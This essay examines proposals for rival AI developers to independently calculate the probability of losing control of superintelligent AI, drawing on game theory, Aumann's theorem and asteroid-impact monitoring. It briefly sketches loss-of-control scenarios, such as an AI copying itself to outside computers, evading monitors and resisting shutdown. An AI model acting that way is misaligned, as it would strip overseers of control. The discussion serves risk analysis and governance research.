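# Independent Recalculation of Catastrophic AI Risk as a Basis for Agreement Between Rivals

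## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Independent recalculation of catastrophic AI risk is a proposal for companies or states that compete to build advanced artificial intelligence and do not trust one another. Each would calculate for itself the probability of losing control of the technology, and matching answers would give them grounds for a safety agreement. Max Tegmark, a professor of physics and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), put the idea to AI companies in May 2025, in an interview for The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that published an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in building powerful AI. Tegmark's request concerned superintelligence, a theoretical AI that surpasses humans in every aspect of intelligence. He wanted the companies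 to calculate the probability that they will lose control of it. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said. He argued that a consensus among several companies' calculations would create the "political will" to agree on global safety regimes.

Tegmark modeled the proposal on the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion, which went ahead after physicists concluded that the bomb would almost certainly not ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton later put the odds at slightly less than one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, uses the term "Compton constant" for the AI equivalent, the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligent AI. Tegmark told the newspaper that he had calculated this probability to be 90%.

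The calculations can lead to a treaty only if several conditions hold, which Tegmark did not spell out in the interview. The companies must be able to calculate such a number. Their answers must agree because they are right, not because they share a mistake. People who distrust the companies, or who work for a competing government, must find that agreement convincing and be willing to give something up to act on it.

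### Which event?

Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. This definition closely follows *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Casper and Mindermann count as loss of control both AI systems actively undermining the people who supervise them and people passively handing control over.

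Other definitions of loss of control vary in strictness. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, control is lost when regaining it would be "extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the risks that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", whether or not they can recover that ability later. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces this definition. A US Senate bill is broader still, including a system that pursues goals other than the intended ones. Under loose definitions, as *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out, a chatbot that gets round one of its own guardrails has technically caused a loss of control event.

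Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, surveyed these definitions for the research organization Apollo Research and found no consensus. They proposed sorting events by how much harm they do and how hard that harm is to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and of maximal severity, as with human extinction. The boundaries are deliberately rough, but they show why two risk calculations are comparable only if they cover the same kind of event. If one company announces a 5% chance of a bounded event and its competitor announces a 5% chance of a strict one, they disagree enormously about the risk despite giving the same number.

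### What a risk figure has to contain

A risk figure is a stated probability of a defined event over a defined period, with its uncertainty range. The number is meaningless without the period, which older industries include in their standards. Engels and colleagues cite US standards of fewer than 10⁻⁵ fatalities per flight hour for aircraft and fewer than 10⁻⁴ core-damage accidents per year for nuclear reactors.

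The Compton constant has a period too, though a less obvious one. Engels and colleagues define it for a single round of oversight, in which trusted weaker AI systems supervise a stronger one, which then helps to supervise one stronger still. Suppose such rounds recur at a regular interval τ, and that one failure means permanent loss of control. If p is the Compton constant, the probability of still having control after time t is

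P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

If p is 10% and there is one round a year, the chance of keeping control falls to one half after about six and a half years and to roughly 35% after ten. With one round a month, it falls to one half in about six and a half months. Two companies could therefore both publish "10%" and face very different risks over the same period, because their rounds happen at different rates. The formula treats every round as equally risky, which is surely too simple.

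The conditions attached to an estimate matter just as much. Tegmark's 90% assumes that highly advanced AI exists. Someone who accepts that figure and sees a one-in-five chance that anybody builds such a system in the next ten years should put the ten-year risk from it at 18%, so two people who give estimates of 90% and 18% may hold the same opinion.

Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic provided a public example in September 2026. He leads alignment science, which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted a post in which he wrote of the possibility that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." According to Gaydio, he also wrote in the post that "the risk from present models is low". The two statements are consistent because his estimate of more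 than 10% covers a decade in which he expects AI to help build much more capable successors to present models.

Anthropic's official assessment is compatible with both statements. In August 2026 the company published a risk report, a developer's argument about how much catastrophic risk its models pose. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". That rating is a word rather than a probability, and it applies to particular models that Anthropic had already trained.

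Hubinger's number specifies both an event and a period, unlike most such numbers, but it is still not a full risk figure. "More than 10%" is only a minimum and could mean 11% or 80%, and GDN Online noted that he did not spell out how AI would cause extinction. Gaydio reported that Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to the British politician Keir Starmer, nevertheless cited Hubinger's comments in a letter calling for a new multinational treaty on AI. A politician's letter is far from a treaty, but this one slightly complicates Tegmark's claim, because Jones wrote it without waiting for the number to be recalculated.

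### The spread of personal estimates

Hubinger's post prompted a wave of press coverage of p(doom), AI researchers' shorthand for their best guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe. Two Axios articles, *Here's how AI could kill us all* and *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, collected the best-known guesses that month. The table lists them with Hubinger's and Tegmark's, along with the event each person was estimating, as the press reported it.

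| Person | Estimate | Event | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | p(doom), not defined further | None given | Axios |
| Max Tegmark | 90% | Highly advanced AI poses an existential threat | None given | The Guardian |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | Axios |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | p(doom), not defined further | None given | Axios |
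| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer and Nobel laureate | 10–20% | Human extinction | None given | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Axios |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | No number; "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | p(doom), not defined further | None given | Axios |

Only one row has a time period, and "doom" means extinction to some people and the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control to others. Different lists can also report the same person's view differently. Engels and colleagues put Hinton among those who think loss of control is the default outcome once superintelligence exists, while his figure for extinction is 10–20%. He can hold both views, because humans might never build superintelligence, or might lose control of it and survive. Their paper gives Amodei's guess as 10–20% for loss of control, while Axios gives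 it as 10–25% for a catastrophic outcome.

Better definitions would narrow the spread but are unlikely to close the gap between Yampolskiy and LeCun. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes expert disagreement about loss of control to different expectations of what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and how people will deploy them. The people who gave these estimates also did not calculate them in the sense Tegmark has in mind. Hinton told CNN that anybody who offers such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

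### Calculating, repeating, reviewing

Engineers who need a probability for an accident that has rarely or never happened usually break the accident into a sequence of events. An event tree starts from an initiating event and branches at each point where a safeguard might work or fail. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of that branch's outcome. Suppose a company estimates a 10% chance over ten years that an AI system tries to copy itself onto outside computers, a 20% chance that its monitors miss the attempt, and a 50% chance that nobody can then shut the copies down. The probability that all three happen is 1%.

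A fault tree works in the opposite direction, starting from the accident, such as "nobody can shut the system down", and tracing it back to the failures that could produce it. AND gates join failures that must occur together, and OR gates join failures that are each enough on their own. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains that analysts can use the finished diagram to identify the smallest combinations of failures that cause the accident and to estimate its probability.

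Both diagrams need numbers. Where no data exist, analysts turn to expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting probability judgments from specialists. These judgments reflect the specialists' biases. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of an expert who overestimates a risk because they vividly remember a recent, high-profile failure. AI forecasts rely heavily on judgment, and Casper and Mindermann describe assessing loss-of-control risk as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

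Once one company has produced its 1%, a competitor can respond in several ways that are easy to confuse.

It can repeat the calculation with the same tree and the same inputs. This catches slips in the arithmetic, and very little else.

It can carry out an outside review, examining the company's argument and evidence without deriving a figure of its own. For example, it can check whether there is any support for the claim that monitors would miss only one attempt in five. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, does work of this kind. Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR (2026) agreed with the verdict but found several of the supporting claims weak, and admitted that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks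 without a major incident. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined another part of Anthropic's case, the risk from AI that automates research and development, and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. Readers learn from such a finding that they shouldn't rely on the company's answer, but not what the right answer is.

Independent recalculation requires more, because the competitor derives the risk figure itself, with its own people and reasoning, and without starting from the company's answer. Its analysts might draw a different tree, for example by adding a route in which no AI system escapes, but people hand over so many functions that switching the systems off becomes unthinkable. If they put that route at 3%, their total is about 4%, and the gap between that and the company's 1% reveals what the company left out. If they had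 overlooked the same route, both sides would have reported 1% and been reassured. This would be a shared error, meaning a mistake or omission common to two calculations that their agreement does not reveal.

Finally, the two rivals could build one model together. Joint work may be the quickest way to find out which inputs they dispute, and it may improve their relations. But a joint model's estimate is only one piece of evidence about the risk, however many parties sign it.

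### Who the rivals are, and why they doubt each other

Tegmark addressed companies, but he wanted global rules, which need governments. "Rivals" therefore covers competing developers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and competing states, above all the United States and China. These rivals do cooperate on some things. The contributors to the Singapore document include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, and Tegmark sits on its steering committee. The contributors took part as individuals, however, and agreed on a list of research priorities. Casper and Mindermann observe that companies and nations often compete on AI capabilities, but that research on managing risk is often a mutual interest, "at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property".

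A rival's statement about risk is hard to believe because the rival can benefit from calling the risk either low or high. A company may call it low because it wants to keep selling its product. When Anthropic and OpenAI warned of high risk, critics told Axios that the companies were hyping their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that favors dominant firms. Hubinger's post came weeks before Anthropic's stock market listing, and many people read it as what Axios called "fear marketing". A developer that slows down alone also risks falling behind, so its competitors have reason to wonder whether a warning is meant to slow everyone or only them.

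Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose warning Hubinger was endorsing, had just resigned from Anthropic. His resignation is evidence that he meant the warning sincerely and not as marketing, but he could still be wrong about the probability.

Outsiders also lack the means to check. Developers hold models nobody else has seen. The August risk report described one, "Model 2", that Anthropic used heavily in-house and had no plans to release. Gaydio, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic chose not to let Britain's AI Security Institute test its newest model before launch. A competitor can recalculate the risk with its own analysts and reasoning, but it still depends on the company it distrusts for the facts about such models.

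## The case for calculating the risk separately

### A rival's word

Suppose one AI company tells a competitor that there is a 60% chance of losing control of the systems they are both building. The competitor would slow down if it believed this, and the first company would gain from the slowdown whether or not the figure was true. Economists call a message like this cheap talk, because the sender loses nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot check it.

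Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models a well-informed sender whose message influences a receiver's action, which affects them both. In the model's equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behavior alone, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies.

A small example shows how much information this loses. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The competitor wants to slow down in proportion to the risk, while the informed company always wants it to slow down as if the risk were ten points higher. Each side's losses grow with the square of the distance from the response it wants. If the competitor took exact figures at face value, a company that knew the risk was 40% would announce 50%. Knowing this, the competitor ignores exact figures. The company can credibly say only whether the risk is below or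 above 30%, and the competitor responds as if it were 15% or 65%, the averages of the two ranges. The dividing line falls at 30% because a company that knows the risk is exactly 30% wants a response of 40%, which is equally far from 15% and 65%. If the company wanted an extra 25 points or more, the competitor could learn nothing from what it said.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the extremes on either side of this example. A sender can reveal everything to a receiver who wants the same thing, but messages are worthless when one side's gain is always the other's loss. AI rivals are between these extremes, since none of them wants to lose control of AI but each would like the others to be more careful than itself.

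Under Tegmark's proposal, a competitor that calculates the risk with its own analysts doesn't need to believe the company's announcement. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which the receiver can verify information, so a sender can withhold facts but not lie about them. Recalculation moves a risk figure partway toward the second case. A company could still hide an embarrassing test result, but it would struggle to pass off a 5% risk as 60% once its competitor's analysts had calculated a figure far below 60%.

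Matching estimates are also evidence of honesty. If both sides seal their answers before exchanging them and both answers are 20%, neither side can have picked its number to suit the other's. A mismatch is harder to interpret. If a company calculates 20% but reports 2%, a competitor that also calculated 20% cannot tell whether the company is lying or honestly disagrees.

### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. Priors are the probabilities they assign before seeing any evidence, and posteriors are the probabilities they assign afterwards. Common knowledge means that each person knows both posteriors, knows that the other knows them, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

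He illustrated the theorem with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start out thinking every possible bias is equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. Working this out is harder if neither knows how many times the other tossed the coin, because 2/3 could come from one toss or from four. They then have to keep exchanging revised figures, and the theorem implies that the figures will eventually be equal.

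The proof starts with the smallest set of possibilities that the two people commonly know to contain the truth. The first person's evidence divides this set into pieces. Because their posterior is common knowledge, it must be the same in every piece, so it is also the probability over the whole set. The same reasoning applies to the second person, whose evidence divides the set differently. The two posteriors are therefore equal, because both are the probability of the same event over the same set, calculated from the same prior.

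A passage reproduced in Econlib's *Cowen and Hanson's “Are Disagreements Honest?” summarizes the theoretical case* (2015) calls another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". Two developers could therefore, in principle, learn from each other's evidence by swapping probabilities, which is attractive to companies that want to keep their test results and models secret.

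A probability can summarize only so much, however. If two people each see one of two tossed fair coins, both will say there is a 50% chance that the coins match. Repeating that figure to each other will never change either one's mind, although sharing what they saw would give them the answer. Two companies could likewise agree on a risk figure while one had evidence about what its model would attempt and the other had evidence about whether monitors would catch it.

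Rivals also fail to meet some of Aumann's conditions. He obtains common knowledge by supposing that the two people "tell each other their posteriors and trust each other". When a company publishes a figure, it becomes common knowledge that the company announced it, but not that the company believes it. Applying the theorem therefore requires the trust that the proposal is meant to supply. Even knowing each other's true figures isn't enough. Aumann gives an example in which one person's posterior is 1/2, the other's is 1/3, and each knows both figures. They still disagree because the second person is unsure whether the first knows the 1/3.

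The assumption of common priors is doubtful too. Two engineers can read the same test results and still disagree if one expects any very capable system to seek power and the other expects it to do as it is told. The economist John Harsanyi held that people's probabilities should differ only when their information does. Aumann concedes that his own theorem might count against this view, because people who respect one another's opinions do go on disagreeing. But he suggests that they may suspect each other of systematic bias, and he credits the psychologist Amos Tversky with the idea that people disregard unpleasant information. A company that would lose billions of dollars by pausing has an obvious reason to disregard such information.

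In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman identifies four further assumptions in Aumann's proof. One is that both people have common knowledge of which prior they share. Another is that they have common knowledge that each of them updates it correctly, which is not true of rivals who suspect each other of wishful thinking.

The theorem does not guarantee that rivals will converge, then, but it narrows down the reasons they might not. If two companies are still at 5% and 50% after a long exchange, they may have started from different priors, someone may be lying or reasoning badly, or they may doubt each other's honesty or competence. To test for different priors, each company can redo its calculation with the other's starting assumptions.

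### Mistakes in the argument

Even a company that trusted its competitor completely would have a reason to want a second calculation, because honest analysts make mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the total risk is

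P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

The overall risk is the chance that the argument is sound times the risk if it is sound, plus the chance that it is flawed times the risk if it is flawed.

Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the risk is one in 10,000. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion to the total risk. The possibility that it is flawed contributes 1% of one in 10,000, or one in a million. The total is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Because nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, making the original calculation more precise would barely change the total.

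If a second team derives the risk fully independently, with the same 1% chance of a flaw, and gets the same answer, the probability that both arguments are flawed is only one in 10,000. If the risk when both are flawed is still one in 10,000, the flaw term shrinks to one in 100 million, and the total falls to about one in 90 million. A third derivation would bring the total close to the original one in a billion, and further derivations would reduce it very little. This assumes that the teams share no errors and that the true risk is one in a billion as long as at least one derivation is sound.

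The 1% isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which roughly 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or transcription.

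Tegmark helped to find one of their examples. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, physicists considered whether its collisions could create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. An influential analysis put the chance below two in a billion per year of operation. It relied on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument. Even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error, which is far higher than the calculated risk.

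The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in its safety report that the experts had missed. The Earth's survival so far is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to consider the question otherwise. They corrected for this and still found the collider safe, with a risk below one in a trillion per year. Their correction reused part of the earlier Brookhaven analysis, so it was not wholly independent, and any mistake in that part would have carried over.

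Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. In estimating the risk of an asteroid impact, the theory is gravity, the model includes which planets to take into account, and the calculations turn these into a probability. Repeating someone's arithmetic tests only the calculations, but deriving the risk afresh also tests the model. Ord and colleagues say reproducibility appears to be "the most effective way of removing many of these errors". They also recommend deriving the risk from different theories and models, and having a team of devil's advocates challenge the team that makes the assessment.

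The thousandfold correction in the worked example depends on the calculated risk being tiny. Ord and colleagues note that a small chance of error hardly changes a calculated risk that is already moderately high. Most published guesses about AI catastrophe are at least 10%, so a second calculation has a less dramatic effect on them, but it can still matter because arguments about AI are probably flawed much more often than 1% of the time. If the calculated risk is 10%, and there is a 30% chance that the argument is flawed and a 40% risk if it is, the total risk is 19%. An independent second derivation that agreed would lower it to just under 13%. That difference could easily decide whether a government allows a project to continue.

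If an argument for a very high estimate, such as Tegmark's for 90%, is flawed, the true figure is more likely to be lower than higher. A company that thinks the danger is exaggerated therefore has as much reason to ask for a recalculation as one that thinks it is being ignored.

### Asteroid monitoring

Separate groups of astronomers have been calculating the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact for more than two decades. The practice grew out of a scare in 1998, when the director of the Minor Planet Center, which collects the world's asteroid observations, predicted that an asteroid about a kilometer wide would pass very close to the Earth in 2028. According to *The Aegis Orbit Determination and Impact Monitoring System* (Fenucci, Faggioli and colleagues, 2024), the turmoil among scientists and in the media convinced astronomers that they needed a systematic approach. The University of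 Pisa started a monitoring service called NEODyS in 1999, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) soon built its own system, Sentry. The European Space Agency (ESA) has published its own impact probabilities since 2020, using a system now called Aegis.

All these systems begin by fitting an orbit to the observations. Because the observations are imprecise, many slightly different orbits fit them about equally well. The software therefore follows thousands of "virtual asteroids" on possible orbits up to 100 years into the future and looks for the ones that can hit the Earth. Counting the hits would be too slow. *NEOForCE* (Vavilov and Hestroffer, 2025) calculates that even a rough estimate of a probability p by this method requires about 10/p virtual asteroids, or ten million for a one-in-a-million risk. The monitoring systems therefore use different shortcuts. Aegis searches along the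 line on which the asteroid's position is most uncertain, whereas the current version of Sentry samples the whole region of uncertainty.

Analysts at the three centers compare their results daily, and if a case is serious enough, they verify it together before any of them publishes. Fenucci and colleagues argue that two identical systems would be no use because they would not let the centers investigate different techniques. When they compared the highest impact probabilities from Aegis and Sentry, about 85% agreed to within a factor of ten. *Frequently Asked Questions for Impact Risk Assessment*, an archived guide to Sentry, describes such differences as unremarkable and reports excellent agreement on the more serious cases. A factor of ten hardly matters when the risk is one in a million, but for AI it could be the difference between 5% and 50%.

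Vavilov and Hestroffer built their own system, NEOForCE, to provide another check. In tests on five asteroids, it recovered most of the possible impacts on Sentry's list with probabilities above one in ten million. It also found several that were not on the list, with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a million. Some of these may reflect the different orbit solutions that NEOForCE starts from, but the purpose of a second calculation is to look for such omissions.

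The centers faced their most public test in early 2025. On December 27, 2024, a telescope in Chile had discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 meters wide that seemed to have a small chance of hitting the Earth on December 22, 2032. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, reports that all three systems initially put the probability at about 0.05%, and that their results were within 20% of one another. This small difference was enough to change the asteroid's rating on the Torino scale, which rates impact hazards from 0 to 10. The two European results gave it a 1, and NASA's gave it a 0.

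As the odds rose toward 1%, the centers no longer worked entirely separately. *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia 2025), a presentation by one of the JPL analysts, describes meetings on January 22 and 23 at which the three teams compared results and discussed how much weight to give each observation and which ones to reject. They decided that minor differences were acceptable, but that all of them should cross 1% at the same time, which they did on January 27. Crossing 1% triggers an official warning from the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a collaboration of observers and modelers that the United Nations recommended. The close agreement after January is therefore weaker evidence for independent recalculation than the agreement in December, when each team produced its first result before comparing it with the others.

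The estimated odds of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth peaked on February 18, at 3.1% in NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) and 2.8% in ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025). By the next day, new observations had cut NASA's figure to 1.5% and ESA's to 1.4%. ESA's running log (2025) shows 0.16% by February 21. On February 24, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) reported that all three centers had calculated 0.004%, and ESA published 0.001% the next day.

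It is normal for the estimated odds of an impact to rise and then suddenly fall. Each new observation shrinks the region where the asteroid might be in 2032. While the Earth is still inside that region, it takes up a growing share of the space, so the odds rise. Once the Earth is outside, the odds drop sharply. In *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) used images that the James Webb Space Telescope took in February 2026 to rule out an impact with the Moon in 2032, which had still had a probability of about 4%. They also ruled out any impact with the Earth for the next century. Three groups within the team measured the asteroid's position by different methods and got consistent results.

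Agreement about asteroid risk comes easily, partly because the physics is well known and the forces that are hard to model barely matter. For example, the push an asteroid gets from radiating heat added only 5% to the uncertainty in de Wit and colleagues' prediction for 2032. NASA and ESA also have no reason to mislead each other, since neither gains if the other overestimates the danger from an asteroid. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, their interests are close to identical, so they could probably have believed each other's estimates without recalculating them.

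Most importantly, everyone who calculates an asteroid's impact risk can work from the same observations. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) counts 504 observations from 63 stations, and the Minor Planet Center makes its data freely available. A skeptical government could download the measurements and calculate the odds of an impact for itself. There is no equivalent of the Minor Planet Center for data from AI companies.

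## The case against resting an agreement on a calculated figure

There are two main objections to resting an AI agreement on a calculated probability. One is that nobody can calculate a meaningful figure. The other is that rivals don't need one, because they can agree on limits and inspections while disagreeing about the odds.

### Numbers without a method

Geoffrey Hinton puts the risk at 10–20% but calls all such figures wild guesses. He told CNN in August 2026 that people who offer them are "just giving you their gut feeling," as quoted by Axios. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) gives his reason, which is that there isn't enough evidence to calculate precise probabilities.

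Hinton still thinks some guesses are better than others. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese news report on his BBC interview that September, says he called 10% a not unreasonable estimate and 1% a silly one, but insisted that nobody knows how to calculate the probability. Fortune reported an earlier interview in which he said the probability of AI taking control was very likely between 1% and 99%, and that nearly all experts could agree on that range.

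Even a range this wide can be useful. In Constantin (2026), *'We're creating alien beings'*, Hinton points out that nobody would board a bus after hearing that it had a 10% chance of crashing. Most people would also stay off at 1% or 50%, so they don't need to know which figure is right. Rivals could base a treaty on such a range if the treaty only obliged them to take the danger seriously. They would need a narrower range to decide how much each should give up, because a 2% risk justifies much smaller sacrifices than a 90% risk.

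Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the guesses are of no use to governments. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) starts from the liberal democratic principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts AI because of a probability must therefore be able to justify the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to companies using forecasts for their own decisions, so the calculations Tegmark wanted from companies would be acceptable to them for that purpose. But Tegmark wanted the results to lead to global regulation, and their objection applies to regulation on that basis.

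They see only three ways for a forecaster to persuade a skeptic, which are past observations, theory and personal judgment.

An estimate based on past observations needs a reference class, a set of earlier events similar enough to the one in question. Car insurers can use accidents involving similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by about 20% depending on the data they choose. For AI catastrophe, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They concede that no event has a perfect reference class and that the difference between car accidents and AI catastrophe is one of degree.

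A good theory can make up for missing observations. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can model how frequency changes with size, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts larger than any they have seen. The future of AI depends on technological progress and on how people govern it, and nobody has a comparable theory of either. Some forecasters estimate how much computing power human-level AI will need by assuming that it will match the brain's, but even a correct estimate would give no information about whether people could control such an AI.

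Only judgment remains, and it varies widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among specialist forecasters. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with money at stake, but few changed their minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' records on other questions are little reason to trust them on rare events, because such records show almost nothing about skill with those events. They imagine a perfect forecaster, who always gives the true probability, and a cautious one, who does the same but never goes below a floor, ε, of 1%. The two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The perfect forecaster's average score is better by an amount on the order of ε², because the floor affects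 only 1% of the events and changes the score little even for those. Luck affects the scores far more. Under the common logarithmic scoring rule, it would take about 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million, to be 95% sure that the perfect forecaster would score better.

The problem is easier than the setup makes it look. If both forecasters answered the same questions, luck would affect them almost equally. If those questions were also all about events with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand would be enough to tell the forecasters apart. This test is feasible, but it wouldn't resolve the objection about reference classes, because someone who is good at predicting rare floods may have no special insight into AI.

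Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that estimates can converge without getting better. The tournament's medians are now public, so future forecasters may start from them and adjust only slightly. Rivals who have read the same estimates could do this too, and produce matching figures without ever seeing each other's work.

### The probabilities behind decisions

Within days of the essay's publication, the Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accused Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian epistemology, which treats a probability as a degree of belief that people revise as evidence comes in. On that view, even a unique event can have a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this, but they object that nobody has justified the particular probabilities people quote about AI.

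A better reply is that governments and companies have to act on probabilities, whether or not they state them. Suppose that delaying an AI project for a year would cost $50 billion and would halve the risk of a catastrophe valued at $100 trillion. By ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, the delay is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.1%. A government that rejects the delay is acting as if the risk were below 0.1%. If it publishes its figure, other people can demand to know where the figure came from.

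*AI Survival Stories* (2026) attempts this kind of openness. It sorts the ways humanity might survive AI into a taxonomy, examines the difficulties facing each, and uses the taxonomy to produce rough estimates of the probability that AI destroys humanity. The estimates may be poor, but unlike a gut feeling, they let a reader who thinks they are too high point to the route to survival that deserves better odds.

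Narayanan and Kapoor distrust cost-benefit reasoning about catastrophic AI risk. When billions of lives are at stake, even a 1% estimate can seem to justify stopping AI development, although no method supports the estimate. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also want governments to reject restrictions on AI development because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk.

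A reader commenting on the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader added that policies should also do some good if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated part of this in a note, where they put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. A developer who believes that its competitor is endangering everyone would put the burden on the competitor. Better calculations won't settle that disagreement, because it is about who should have to justify themselves when the evidence is poor.

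Another reader raised a problem that affects even a careful calculation. If people are sure to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of an impact is close to zero, even though they still need to prepare. Astronomers avoid this confusion by calculating the risk if people do nothing. AI has no such baseline, because developers work on controlling their systems as a normal part of making a product. One rival might calculate a 30% risk without a treaty and the other a 5% risk with one, and both could be right. Whoever calculates a figure for negotiations has to specify which safeguards and agreements they assumed.

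### Limits instead of probabilities

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, strongly disagrees with Hinton about the risk. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that he puts the chance of an AI doomsday at 0%. Yet Constantin notes that Huang also said AI labs that lack control should not ship their products. In October 2026 Hinton, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and about 400 other scientists asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI models capable of hacking, and to record when containment fails. Huang's remark falls far short of endorsing that request, but without either having to change his probability, he and Hinton both accept that developers should keep control of what they build.

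An if-then commitment makes this kind of rule precise. If tests show that a model has reached a certain capability, its developer must have certain protections in place, or stop developing or deploying the model until it does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the two halves as paired thresholds, one for a measurable sign of risk and the other for a measurable sign that the protections work.

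OpenAI's framework contains an unusually specific capability threshold for AI that speeds up its own improvement. AI crosses it by delivering an advance comparable to the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. Two companies could adopt this threshold without agreeing on the probability of losing control, even if one puts it at 1% and the other at 50%. Each would need to give the other's inspectors, or a single outside assessor, access to its records.

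Few existing commitments are this precise. Stelling and colleagues, who work mainly at the risk-management organization SaferAI, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means that the company doesn't mention the matter, and 10% that it barely acknowledges it. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

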